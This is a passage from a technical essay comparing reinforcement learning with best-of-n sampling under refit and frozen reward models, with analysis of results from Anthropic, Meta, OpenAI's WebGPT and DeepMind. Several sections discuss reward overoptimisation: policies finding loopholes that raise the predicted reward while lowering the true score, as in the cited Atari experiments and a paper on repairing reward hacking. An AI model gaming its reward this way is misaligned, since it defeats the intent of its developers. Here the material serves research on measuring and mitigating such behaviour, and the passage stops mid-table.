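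### Four ways refitting upsets a comparison

In the example, the two methods optimise different scores. RL under $r_1$ removes fabrications while best-of-16 under $r_0$ selects for them, so the comparison would favour RL even if the two methods worked identically. The other three problems are easier to miss.

A refit reward model has usually used more human labels. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that they trained their online policies on about 20% more comparisons than their static ones. The online policies also had better RL settings and a preference model that could read longer conversations. Bai and colleagues ruled out these differences in an experiment with equal-sized datasets and the same RL settings, where crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained on the newer mixture.

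That experiment is a good measure of a signal effect under RL, although the RL prompts also differed because they came partly from the two datasets. It has no best-of-n arm, so it can't be used to estimate the optimiser effect. The number of labels also matters by itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), whose experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the template for comparing both methods under one frozen reward model, found that training the reward model on more comparisons led to better gold scores.

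Refitting also lets people correct one method's exploits and not the other's. In the example, only 2% of random pairs of the starting policy's answers contain exactly one fabrication, compared with 32% of pairs from the RL policy trained under $r_0$. The refit reward model learns about fabrication mainly because RL produced so much of it. But raters only needed to see heavily selected answers, and best-of-16 would have worked nearly as well, since 25% of its pairs contain exactly one fabrication.

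Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found evidence of such corrections. They trained agents to play nine Atari games while repeatedly refitting a reward model on comparisons between clips of the agents' play. In most experiments, a simulated annotator made the comparisons from the true game score. They then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward and lowered the true score.

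During joint training, annotators can mark down behaviour that exploits the reward model as soon as it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and they present this as a reason to keep people in the loop. That is a good reason for a developer, but it creates a problem for an experimenter, because the RL policy's behaviour then results from both RL and repeated corrections of RL's mistakes. A best-of-n baseline that uses the old reward model gets none of these corrections, and one that uses the new reward model gets corrections aimed at RL's mistakes rather than its own.

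Scores are not comparable across reward models either. Two separately trained reward models share no zero point, because adding a constant to every score does not affect training. Bai and colleagues scored several thousand held-out samples with each preference model, then subtracted that model's mean score on them from all its scores. They noted that unrelated plots in their paper may have used different held-out samples. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average was zero.

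Centring makes graphs easier to read, but scores from different reward models still aren't comparable. In the fabrication example, best-of-16 averages 0.45 under $r_0$, and RL averages almost exactly 0 under $r_1$. Subtracting the starting policy's average under each reward model changes these figures to 0.42 and 0.03. Best-of-16 still appears well ahead, although it fabricates in 15% of its answers and the RL policy hardly ever does. Only a common gold standard can rank policies that were optimised against different reward models.

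The scale of the scores matters as well as the zero point. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps because deep RL is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. Suppose $r_0$ had scored fabrications 1 instead of 3. Best-of-16 would behave exactly as before, because the ranking of answers would be the same, but RL would fabricate in 6.9% of answers instead of 80.3% and would look safer than best-of-16.

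### Matching how hard each method optimises

Sharing a reward model is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, because one method may optimise harder than the other. Under $r_0$ in the example, best-of-n reaches RL's fabrication rate of 80% when $n$ is about 162. Because the example has only two scores, each method can only change the proportion of fabrications, so at that $n$ both produce the same distribution of answers. The 65-point gap between RL and best-of-16 came entirely from the choice of $\beta$ and $n$.

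Matching on KL distance can also go wrong. The RL policy under $r_0$ is 3.2 nats from the starting policy. The usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives the same distance for best-of-66, which fabricates in 48% of answers. A researcher relying on the formula would report an optimiser effect of 32 points where none exists. The formula assumes that no two drafts tie, but most do here, so the true distance for best-of-66 is about 1.5 nats. Real reward models rarely give exact ties, but researchers should still check how well a distance measure suits their case before matching on it.

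Lambert's textbook notes that papers often include best-of-n as a baseline for RLHF training methods. Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but the textbook considers comparisons with PPO valid in some contexts because researchers can still measure KL distance. This makes the methods comparable in principle, but the textbook doesn't say which $n$ corresponds to a given RL run, and this seems to vary enormously between tasks.

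*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how many drafts best-of-n from an early checkpoint would need to catch up with later checkpoints given the same number of drafts. For a model trained by RL to write programs that draw pictures, the estimate is between $10^6$ and $10^8$. The paper cites earlier work on mathematics in which only 100 to 1,000 were enough. The larger figures are rough because they come from extending fitted lines to find where the curves would cross. Still, comparing RL with best-of-64 on both tasks could show a modest advantage for RL on one and a huge advantage on the other without showing whether RL does anything that more selection would not.

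Optimising harder doesn't always give better results. If a researcher tests only one $n$ and one RL checkpoint, one method may still be improving while the other has begun to overoptimise. A fair comparison therefore needs results at several optimisation strengths for each method.

### What "frozen" and "off-policy" require

Proposals for a fair comparison sometimes require a frozen reward model and sometimes one trained on off-policy data. These are separate requirements. A reward model is frozen for a comparison if every method uses it and its weights stay the same from the start of the first method's run to the end of the last. It can be trained beforehand on any data.

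Comparisons are off-policy for a given policy if the answers people compared came from another source. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which developers train a reward model on a fixed set of comparisons and then use it to score answers from the current policy. The scored answers are on-policy, but the comparisons used to train the reward model are off-policy.

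The literal definition of off-policy is too weak for a comparison of methods, because it would allow the reward model for a new RL run to be trained on preference comparisons of answers from last week's policy. At Anthropic, both policies would have started from the same context-distilled model and been trained for high scores, so they would probably share many habits. The reward model should therefore not be trained on answers from any policy that either method has already optimised.

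Freezing a reward model after refitting it on RL samples meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it prevents further corrections but keeps those already made. If the developer in the example freezes $r_1$ and runs both methods against it, neither fabricates citations, but only because raters have already marked down the fabrications that RL produced. The experiment shows that the choice of method doesn't matter under $r_1$, not that it doesn't matter in general.

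This history can also put RL at a disadvantage. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, refit a reward model on one agent's behaviour, froze it, and used it to train new agents from random starting points. One task was to make a simulated robot run. The more RL the first agent received between rounds of comparison, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did, even with the same number of comparisons. With the most RL, nearly all the comparisons involved good running, and McKinney and colleagues suspect that this made the reward model less useful for training agents that couldn't yet run well. They didn't see the same trend in simpler tasks.

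Language models may be less prone to that failure. Anthropic started its RL policies from a capable model and kept the old comparisons in the training data, so its refit preference models still had data on the kind of answer a new policy gives at first. A second result may carry over to language models more easily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether reward functions corrected during one set of RL runs could train new policies, and they mostly could. But in a simulation of glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the runs used for the corrections. A reward model refit on RL samples may therefore be reliable only up to roughly the amount of optimisation that produced those samples.

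A reward model can meet both requirements and still work well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline in which the reward model is fixed after pretraining while the policy continues to learn. In the robot-control tasks, the reward model was frozen when random exploration ended, before it could learn from the trained policy's behaviour. This baseline matched an ideal reference on the true objective in five of seven tasks. In another, Tomato Watering, the policy exploited the frozen reward model. The paper's own method used a model of the environment in that task and the baseline didn't, so the paper says the comparison there "cannot be made fair".

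Meeting both requirements can mean giving up a lot of data. Anthropic's static dataset includes the rejection-sampling data, so it is off-policy for RL but not for best-of-n. Only the base dataset is acceptable for both methods. A researcher using Anthropic's data for a fair comparison would have to set aside 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, including most of those with the highest-scoring answers.

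## The objection that a shared frozen reward model is not neutral

A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score whichever method produced it, but some would say the comparison still isn't fair. RL and best-of-n apply the reward model to different answers and use its scores differently, so it can suit one method better than the other. If RL loses, the researcher may have learned only that this reward model suits best-of-n.

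### Coverage of each method's answers

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that best-of-n always samples from the base model, while RL samples from a policy that changes during training. If the reward model was trained on people's labels of the base model's answers, then every answer it scores for best-of-n comes from the same source as its training data, but the RL policy moves away from that source as it trains.

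Suppose that one in a million of the starting policy's answers contains some trick, and that people label 44,000 pairs of its answers, as many as in Anthropic's base helpfulness dataset. The chance that any of those 88,000 answers contains the trick is about 8%, so the reward model's score for it is mostly a guess. If that guess is far too high, best-of-16 is barely affected, because it returns the trick at most 16 times in a million answers, whereas RL can train the policy to use the trick in most of its answers.

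The rule that the reward model should not learn from any policy that either method has already optimised allows training on comparisons of the starting policy's own answers. These comparisons are off-policy for the trained RL policy but on-policy for best-of-n's drafts, so a rule meant to be fair to both methods gives best-of-n an advantage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) contains a formal version of this point, citing a result that a fixed dataset is enough to compete with any policy the dataset covers well. Data from the starting policy always cover a best-of-n policy to some extent, because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, but they may not cover an RL policy at all.

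The advantage is smaller than it looks, because best-of-n returns only the top of what it samples. Half of best-of-16's winners come from the highest-scoring 4.2% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt, and half of best-of-64's come from the top 1.1%. Among 44,000 random pairs, only about 79 would have both answers in the top 4.2%, and about 5 would have both in the top 1.1%. The reward model therefore has very few labels comparing two high-scoring answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that errors among such answers can harm best-of-n. In a case it constructs, the loss grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times $\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of drafts doubles this minimum loss.

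Staying close to the starting policy can also put best-of-n at a disadvantage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that best-of-n succeeds when the base model covers good answers well, and that when coverage is poor, there is some reward function for which it fails. RL would therefore have an advantage under a reward model that correctly gives high scores to answers the starting policy almost never writes, if RL can find those answers.

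Anthropic's figures are consistent with the coverage argument but do not establish it. Its final online preference model, trained on all the data, agreed with people on 74% of test pairs from the base data, 70% from the rejection-sampling data (answers selected by best-of-k) and 67% from the online data (answers from RL policies).

Anthropic's researchers read this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart, which is a different problem from poor coverage. This preference model had trained on comparisons from all three sources, but fewer from the online policies, so coverage may still have contributed. A direct test would score the same online pairs with two preference models, one trained with online data and one without.

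### Correct ranking and useful spacing

Suppose that coverage is perfect and the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. No other reward model could then pick better drafts for best-of-n, but RL also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Razin and colleagues make the difference precise with two definitions. A reward model's accuracy on a prompt is the share of answer pairs that it orders in the same way as the gold reward. Its reward variance for a policy $\pi$ is

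$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

which is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps. Variance ignores whether they point the right way, and it also depends on the policy, because answers that the policy almost never writes contribute almost nothing.

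Low reward variance slows RL because a policy-gradient step depends on the gaps between scores. The step pushes the policy towards answers that score above its current average, and it pushes harder when the gap is larger or the answer is already common. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, none is far above the average and the gradient almost vanishes. Razin and colleagues show that the higher-order derivatives of the objective also shrink when reward variance is low, so the gradient can't grow quickly after a slow start.

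They then prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which RL takes arbitrarily long to achieve a given gain in gold reward. For the same policy, there is another reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but produces the gain quickly. It scores one good answer far above all the others and ranks the rest backwards. The proof assumes a simplified "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer, and a KL penalty that isn't too large.

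An invented example with four possible answers shows how the two methods can favour different reward models.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's answers | 20% | 40% | 40% | one in a billion |
| Gold reward | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score under reward model P | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Score under reward model Q | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |

Reward model P orders all six pairs correctly, while Q reverses B and C. Both use the full range from −1 to 1, but most of P's range separates D from the rest, and the policy almost never writes D. The reward variance is 0.000056 under P and 0.146 under Q.

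Best-of-4 does better with P, averaging a gold reward of 0.63 against 0.59 under Q, but RL does far better with Q. For a tabular policy with no KL penalty, the gold reward initially rises 54 times as fast under Q as under P. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal RL policy gives answer A 22% of the time under P and more than 99.9% of the time under Q. Best-of-4 gives A 59% of the time under either. A researcher who froze P would conclude that best-of-4 beats RL, and one who froze Q would conclude the opposite.

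Multiplying P's scores by a large number may not fix the problem in real training, because developers estimate the gradient from samples, and scaling up the scores also scales up the noise in the estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change the trends they observed.

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO builds, can drive the probability of the best answers almost to zero while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse. In the case they construct, the starting policy gives an optimal answer at least one time in six, so best-of-16 misses it no more than about 5% of the time. Even with exact gradients, REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse,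 because a penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the optimum is too weak to stop it.

A smaller example shows how training can make the best answer less likely. A policy gives answer A 10% of the time, B 70% and C 20%, and their scores are 1, 0.9 and 0. In a tabular policy, the first REINFORCE updates raise the average score but make A less likely, because B also scores above average and is common enough to get a larger update. If B scored 0.5 instead, the ranking would be the same, so best-of-n would behave the same way, but REINFORCE would make A more likely from the start.

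Coverage collapse is a feature of particular RL algorithms. Huang and colleagues show that repeatedly measuring the KL penalty from the most recent policy, instead of the original one, can mitigate it. A researcher who reports that RL did badly under a frozen reward model should therefore also name the RL algorithm and the policy used as the reference for the KL penalty.

### Experiments with several reward models

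Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family with RLOO, a relative of PPO that needs less compute. They used a strong public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's own answers and comparisons between answers in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also trained the policy with the gold reward itself, and with a compressed version that kept the same ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.

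| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the starting policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

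The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, the five learned ones and the compressed gold reward. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain.

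The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training went on. Under the learned reward models, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. The best reward model for RL therefore depends partly on when training stops.

The table also shows that labelling other models' answers doesn't solve the coverage problem. Training the reward model only on UltraFeedback, rather than on the starting policy's answers, halved the reward variance, which slows RL. It also cut accuracy on the starting policy's answers from 66.0% to 58.7%, which would make best-of-n choose worse drafts. Both methods would do worse, and there is no reason to expect the effects to be equal.

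Those experiments did not test best-of-n. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested reward models under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. For most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each one for best-of-16 on seven standard tests. The drafts came from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had received only supervised training. The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 performance was 0.87.

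They also ran PPO from the same starting policy with 17 of the reward models. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Within that range, freezing a higher-scoring reward model would probably help best-of-n and do little for PPO, so the measured difference between the methods would depend on which reward model was used.

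Some reward models worked well for best-of-16 sampling but not for PPO. PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, or when it had learned from different prompts than PPO used. The lineages didn't have to be very different, since the Tulu policy and the Llama Instruct models behind the mismatched reward models both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model. A weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. Best-of-16 results still tracked the benchmark, but PPO often failed to improve the policy at all with several of the reward models that scored highest on it.

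This is the best direct evidence that a shared reward model can favour best-of-n. It doesn't show by how much, because Malik and colleagues used different sets of tests for the two methods and reported the best checkpoint from each PPO run. They call the drop an on-policy versus off-policy effect, but lineage includes both the reward model's starting weights and the answers it was trained on. An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF.

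Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, provide older and weaker evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the best of 16 answers. They used two reward models of the same size, one trained only on WebGPT's public comparisons and the other on a broader collection. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

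| Training method | WebGPT-only reward model | Broader reward model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.2% | 69.8% | +4.7 points |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 68.2% | 71.0% | +2.8 points |

Khaki and colleagues conclude that PPO is more sensitive to the quality of the reward model. The direction of the result fits Razin and colleagues' theory, since the broader reward model also spread its scores more widely. But each win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If the four errors were independent, the 1.8-point difference between the two changes would have a standard error of about 5.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also did not test best-of-n at inference, because both methods changed the policy's weights.

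### Measuring a shared bias

Researchers who favour freezing can accept all of this and still defend the practice, because a known bias in a shared reward model can be measured. They can run both RL and best-of-n under several frozen reward models that differ in reward variance, lineage or the source of their labels. If RL's disadvantage shrinks as reward variance rises, small gaps between scores probably explain part of it. If RL does worse under every reward model in a varied set, the reward model is a less likely explanation.

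A researcher can test the effect of spacing by compressing a reward model's scores without changing their order, as Razin and colleagues did with the gold reward. Best-of-n then returns the same answers from the same drafts, so any change in the difference between the methods comes from RL.

When each method has its own reward model, the method and the reward model always change together, so repeating the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Running it ten times would only estimate their combined effect more precisely.

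The reply works only if the reward models were trained on different kinds of answers. If all of them were trained on the starting policy's answers, they would have the same gap in coverage, and averaging over them would not remove best-of-n's advantage. Some of them therefore need labels on answers that the starting policy rarely writes, and those answers have to come from a source other than the RL policies being tested.

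## What the published comparisons from refitting pipelines can show

Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind have each published results from pipelines that refit a reward model and include RL. These developers were trying to build good assistants, not to measure what the RL step added. Most of their comparisons changed the reward model, the prompts or the amount of optimisation along with the method, so the gains can't be credited to RL alone. How much each comparison shows about RL depends on what the developers held fixed.

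### New comparisons, same RL settings

Anthropic's best-controlled experiment tested the effect of changing the preference data. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies for helpfulness with identical RL settings. They trained the first policy's preference model on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the second's on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the base, rejection-sampling and online data. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the second policy.

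Both policies were trained with RL, so this difference comes from the reward signal, not from an advantage of RL over best-of-n. Bai and colleagues conclude that "online training works", which is fair if "online training" means refitting the preference model on newer data.

Whether the newer data had to come from RL policies is less clear. The mixture replaced about two thirds of the base comparisons, and half of the replacements were comparisons of best-of-k answers, which a developer can collect without any RL. Those answers could account for the whole improvement. A third run on the same amount of data, using only base and best-of-k comparisons, would have shown whether the RL policies' answers added anything.

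The prompts also changed, because each run drew its RL prompts from its own comparison data, plus prompts that a language model had written. In Anthropic's setup, a prompt is a whole conversation up to the assistant's next reply, and in the newer data better models had written the assistant's earlier replies. The second policy therefore trained on conversations closer to the ones it would have with crowdworkers. This could matter a good deal, because Bai and colleagues traced much of the gap between predicted and actual gains in their online runs to a mismatch between training and test conversations. Some of the second policy's advantage may therefore come from better training prompts rather than more accurate scores.

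### Changes in the people who compared the answers

Anthropic collected the base data first and the online data last, while its pool of crowdworkers was changing and probably improving. Better labels could produce a better preference model even if the same policy had written all the answers.

The pool of crowdworkers was small enough that a few people joining or leaving could matter. When Anthropic first reviewed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided which workers to keep based on how well they wrote in the chats, without checking whether their choices agreed with anyone else's. A later check found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The drift may also have had a downside, since Anthropic discouraged repetition and people who had done the task many times may have moved on to more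 esoteric conversations.

Changes in the pool of crowdworkers can affect the final test too. If later crowdworkers had different tastes from earlier ones, a policy trained on later labels would have an advantage when later crowdworkers judged it. Equal dataset sizes don't remove this advantage; the same people would have to label both datasets over the same period.

Some evidence suggests that crowdworkers' standards changed. Anthropic reports many of its results as Elo scores, which convert win rates into points, so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The scores of the context-distilled models were closer together than those of similar prompted models in an earlier Anthropic study. Bai and colleagues think this is mainly because they changed how they sampled answers. But they also suggest that the pool of crowdworkers may have changed, or that crowdworkers may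 have expected more after spending most of their time with RL-trained models. Comparing scores from different stages of the project is therefore risky, and Anthropic's comparison of RL with best-of-n depends on doing so.

### Online RL and best-of-64 at Anthropic

For this comparison, Bai and colleagues used a preference model trained only on helpfulness to pick the best of 1, 4, 16 or 64 answers from a context-distilled model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred answers picked from larger samples. Best-of-k can't display an answer while the model is still writing it. To control for speed when comparing a best-of-k model with an ordinary one, the researchers therefore showed neither answer until both were complete.

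They then add that their online RL models seem to perform "about as well or better" than best-of-64, "very roughly and heuristically". But they warn that the scores are not directly comparable, because the context-distilled model and the preference models in the best-of-k test came from an earlier stage of the research, with different datasets and settings.

This is the confound between method and reward model in its plainest form. The online policies had trained against newer preference models, while best-of-64 used an old one. Write $r_{\text{early}}$ and $r_{\text{late}}$ for the two. The published comparison estimates

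$$J(\text{RL}, r_{\text{late}}) - J(\text{best-of-64}, r_{\text{early}})$$

and reports that it is about zero or somewhat positive. To find the optimiser effect under the newer preference model, one has to subtract whatever best-of-64 would have gained by switching to $r_{\text{late}}$.

Suppose online RL led best-of-64 by 20 Elo points, a win rate of about 53%. If the newer preference model would have raised best-of-64 by 50 points, best-of-64 would lead by 30 with that model on both sides. If the newer model would have raised it by only 5 points, RL would still lead by 15. Anthropic's result is compatible with either case, so it doesn't show which method is better or by how much.

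Other differences make the comparison even harder to interpret. Some of Anthropic's online policies had trained for harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which reduces helpfulness somewhat, whereas the preference model in the best-of-k test rewarded helpfulness alone. The two methods also optimised to different degrees. Best-of-64 is about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, while Anthropic's RL runs typically stayed below 100 nats. The KL penalty did little to constrain those runs, since at Anthropic's setting a distance of 100 nats would have lowered the reward by only 0.1 points. A larger k might have changed the outcome too, since crowdworkers still preferred best-of-64 to best-of-16.

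Another reason Bai and colleagues expect online training to outperform rejection sampling in the long run is that their final preference model scored the online data higher than the rejection-sampling data. But the rejection-sampling answers were selected by an early preference model, trained only on the base comparisons, while the online policies were trained against later ones. The final preference model had also been trained on comparisons of the online policies' answers. Best-of-16 with a later preference model might have produced answers just as good.

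Elsewhere in the same paper, Bai and colleagues suggest that RL may change a policy in much the same way as best-of-n, which selects among the policy's samples. For much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance, and they saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's earlier results for rejection sampling on summaries. Their suggestion is a conjecture about the proxy score early in training. Two methods with similar score curves can still produce different answers, and the curves don't show whether people would like those answers equally well.

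### PPO at the end of Llama 2's sequence

Meta used rejection-sampling fine-tuning for the versions up to RLHF-V4 and introduced PPO only afterwards. An improvement in the last version can't be attributed to PPO, because too much else changed between versions, including the reward models that Touvron and colleagues used to score the samples.

They also changed which samples they kept. Up to V3, they trained each version only on answers from the version before it. V3 was worse than earlier versions at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems, so for later versions Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues report considerable improvement from this change but give no figures. After V3 they also introduced Ghost Attention, a way of training the model to keep following an instruction throughout a long conversation. All of these changes could have contributed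 to any gain between V3 and V5.

Meta's closest test of PPO is the comparison of V5 before and after the PPO stage, because PPO started from the checkpoint that rejection-sampling fine-tuning had produced. Even in this comparison, PPO may not have trained against the reward model that Meta used to select the fine-tuning samples, which was the best one available at the time.

PPO's reward was based on the safety score for prompts that Meta had marked as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score for everything else. Meta then rescaled the score and subtracted a KL penalty. If Meta ranked the samples for fine-tuning by some other combination of the two scores, the methods optimised different rewards even with identical reward models.

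Even if the rewards were the same, the model after PPO would have had more optimisation than the model before it, because Meta applied PPO on top of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. An improvement would show that further training helped. To show that PPO helped more than further rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Meta would have needed to give the same checkpoint another round of that fine-tuning against the same reward model. That comparison would still leave out best-of-n at inference, because both of Meta's methods change the policy's weights.

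### What happens when the judge changes

Meta tracked its models' progress by their win rate against ChatGPT on 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts, with its own reward models as judges. By this measure, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT on both after V3. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models could be biased towards Llama 2-Chat, so they repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and the answers in random order. The margin shrank, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

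Human raters found the two assistants closer than GPT-4 did. On a separate set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Excluding ties, it won about 53%. Because the prompts were different, the change of judge may not explain the whole drop from GPT-4's figure.

A reward model's score is an especially poor measure of what PPO contributed. PPO trains the policy to raise that score, so it should go up whether or not the answers improve. Scoring with a newer reward model than the one used in training makes the problem less direct, but the two were trained on many of the same comparisons and probably share many errors. Meta also used its latest reward models to choose among candidate models within each round, and used human evaluation only for the major versions. This would tend to select for whatever those reward models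 happened to score highly.

Switching to GPT-4 reduces this circularity but doesn't fix the comparison between versions, because GPT-4 would also prefer a policy that had simply learned from a better reward model.

### WebGPT's shared reward model

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) avoids the main problem in Anthropic's and Meta's comparisons. It used the same reward model for RL and best-of-n sampling, and had people judge the answers. Both methods started from a 175-billion-parameter behaviour-cloned model, which had learned to browse the web and answer questions by imitating human demonstrations. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time.

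These are two separate comparisons with a common baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they imply that people would choose best-of-64 over the RL model about 61% of the time. This is only an estimate, because human preferences don't always fit that model. The RL model also ended further from the starting policy, at about 12 nats over a browsing session compared with 3.2 for best-of-64.

On its face, the comparison favours best-of-n, which also has a much smaller KL distance. Part of the reason may be that best-of-64 can visit more websites over its 64 attempts. Nakano and colleagues also note that RL, unlike best-of-n, needs its settings tuned.

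Another possible reason is the source of the reward model's training data, which Nakano and colleagues say came primarily from behaviour-cloning and rejection-sampling policies. They suggest that this may have made the reward model "more robust to overoptimization by rejection sampling than by RL". If they are right, the two methods shared a reward model but did not get equally reliable scores from it.

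OpenAI's researchers had collected many comparisons to evaluate WebGPT models of various sizes and settings, and they pooled them for training so as not to waste them. About 16,000 went into the final reward models. Many of the answers had already been selected by best-of-n, so the reward model had in effect been refit in a way that may help best-of-n, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned this. Best-of-n may therefore have had the advantage in WebGPT, whereas RL had the newer preference model in Anthropic's comparison.

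Another detail fits this explanation. In some experiments, Nakano and colleagues replaced human judges with a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data. They describe it as a good predictor of human preference when the policy had not been trained with RL against a reward model. The problem with RL answers may therefore go beyond one reward model's accidental errors, but this qualification doesn't show how large the problem was or whether more comparisons of RL answers would have let RL catch up.

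The starting model's settings also mattered. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between behaviour cloning and RL just by tuning how long they trained the behaviour-cloning model and the temperature at which they sampled from it. A comparison with an untuned baseline would have credited RL with gains that tuning could achieve with very little effort.

### Combining RL with reranking

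In WebGPT, best-of-n sampling from the RL model was little better than best-of-n sampling from the behaviour-cloning model, although RL and best-of-n should work better together than either does alone if they improve answers in different ways. Nakano and colleagues offer two possible reasons. RL and best-of-n optimise against the same reward model, so best-of-n may exploit errors that RL has already exploited. RL also makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

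DeepMind's GopherCite is a 280-billion-parameter model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. The paper on it, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), reports agreement with WebGPT's findings on how RL and supervised fine-tuning compare when a reward model reranks the answers.

The agreement is interesting because GopherCite's reward model was trained differently. Menick and colleagues collected ratings of answers from their best current models, retrained the reward model on the growing dataset and ran RL again. They went through this loop four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations. If the best current models included RL policies, the reward model was trained on RL answers, so a lack of such data can't be the whole reason RL adds little to reranking. But the agreement is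 only about what RL adds to reranking, not about how an RL model that answers once compares with a reranked supervised model.

Results for Sparrow, a later DeepMind assistant, seem to point the other way. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the RL-trained model to baselines that relied on prompting, reranking or supervised learning alone. One set of reward models predicted which answer people would prefer, and another predicted whether an answer broke a rule, such as a ban on threats or on claiming to have feelings. Both RL and reranking used these scores.

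Glaese and colleagues also reranked answers from the RL policy at test time to improve it further. Their result is therefore better evidence that RL can add to the gains from reranking than that RL beats reranking. Reranking has an advantage here similar to the one in WebGPT. Half of the candidate answers use a web search and half don't, so the reward models can score both kinds after they are written, whereas a model that writes a single answer has to choose whether to search beforehand.

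Sparrow's reward models were repeatedly retrained on new data from successively improved policies, including ones trained with RL. An RL policy and a reranked baseline would share a reward model only if both came from the same round. If the RL policy came from a later round, some of its advantage may come from the newer reward models.

RL added something in Sparrow and almost nothing in WebGPT. The history of the reward models could explain this difference, since Sparrow's were trained on samples from RL policies and WebGPT's mainly on data from other sources. But the two projects also used different base models, tasks and RL algorithms, and GopherCite doesn't fit the pattern well if its reward model was also trained on RL answers.

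| Comparison | Same reward model? | Source of reward-model data | Judge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues: two RL runs on equal amounts of data | No, by design | Base data only, or an even mixture of base, rejection-sampling and online data | Crowdworkers | The newer data and prompts helped under RL; there is no test of RL against best-of-n |
| Bai and colleagues: online RL and best-of-64 | No | Later data including RL answers for RL; earlier helpfulness data for best-of-64 | Crowdworkers | Either method could be better under a shared preference model |
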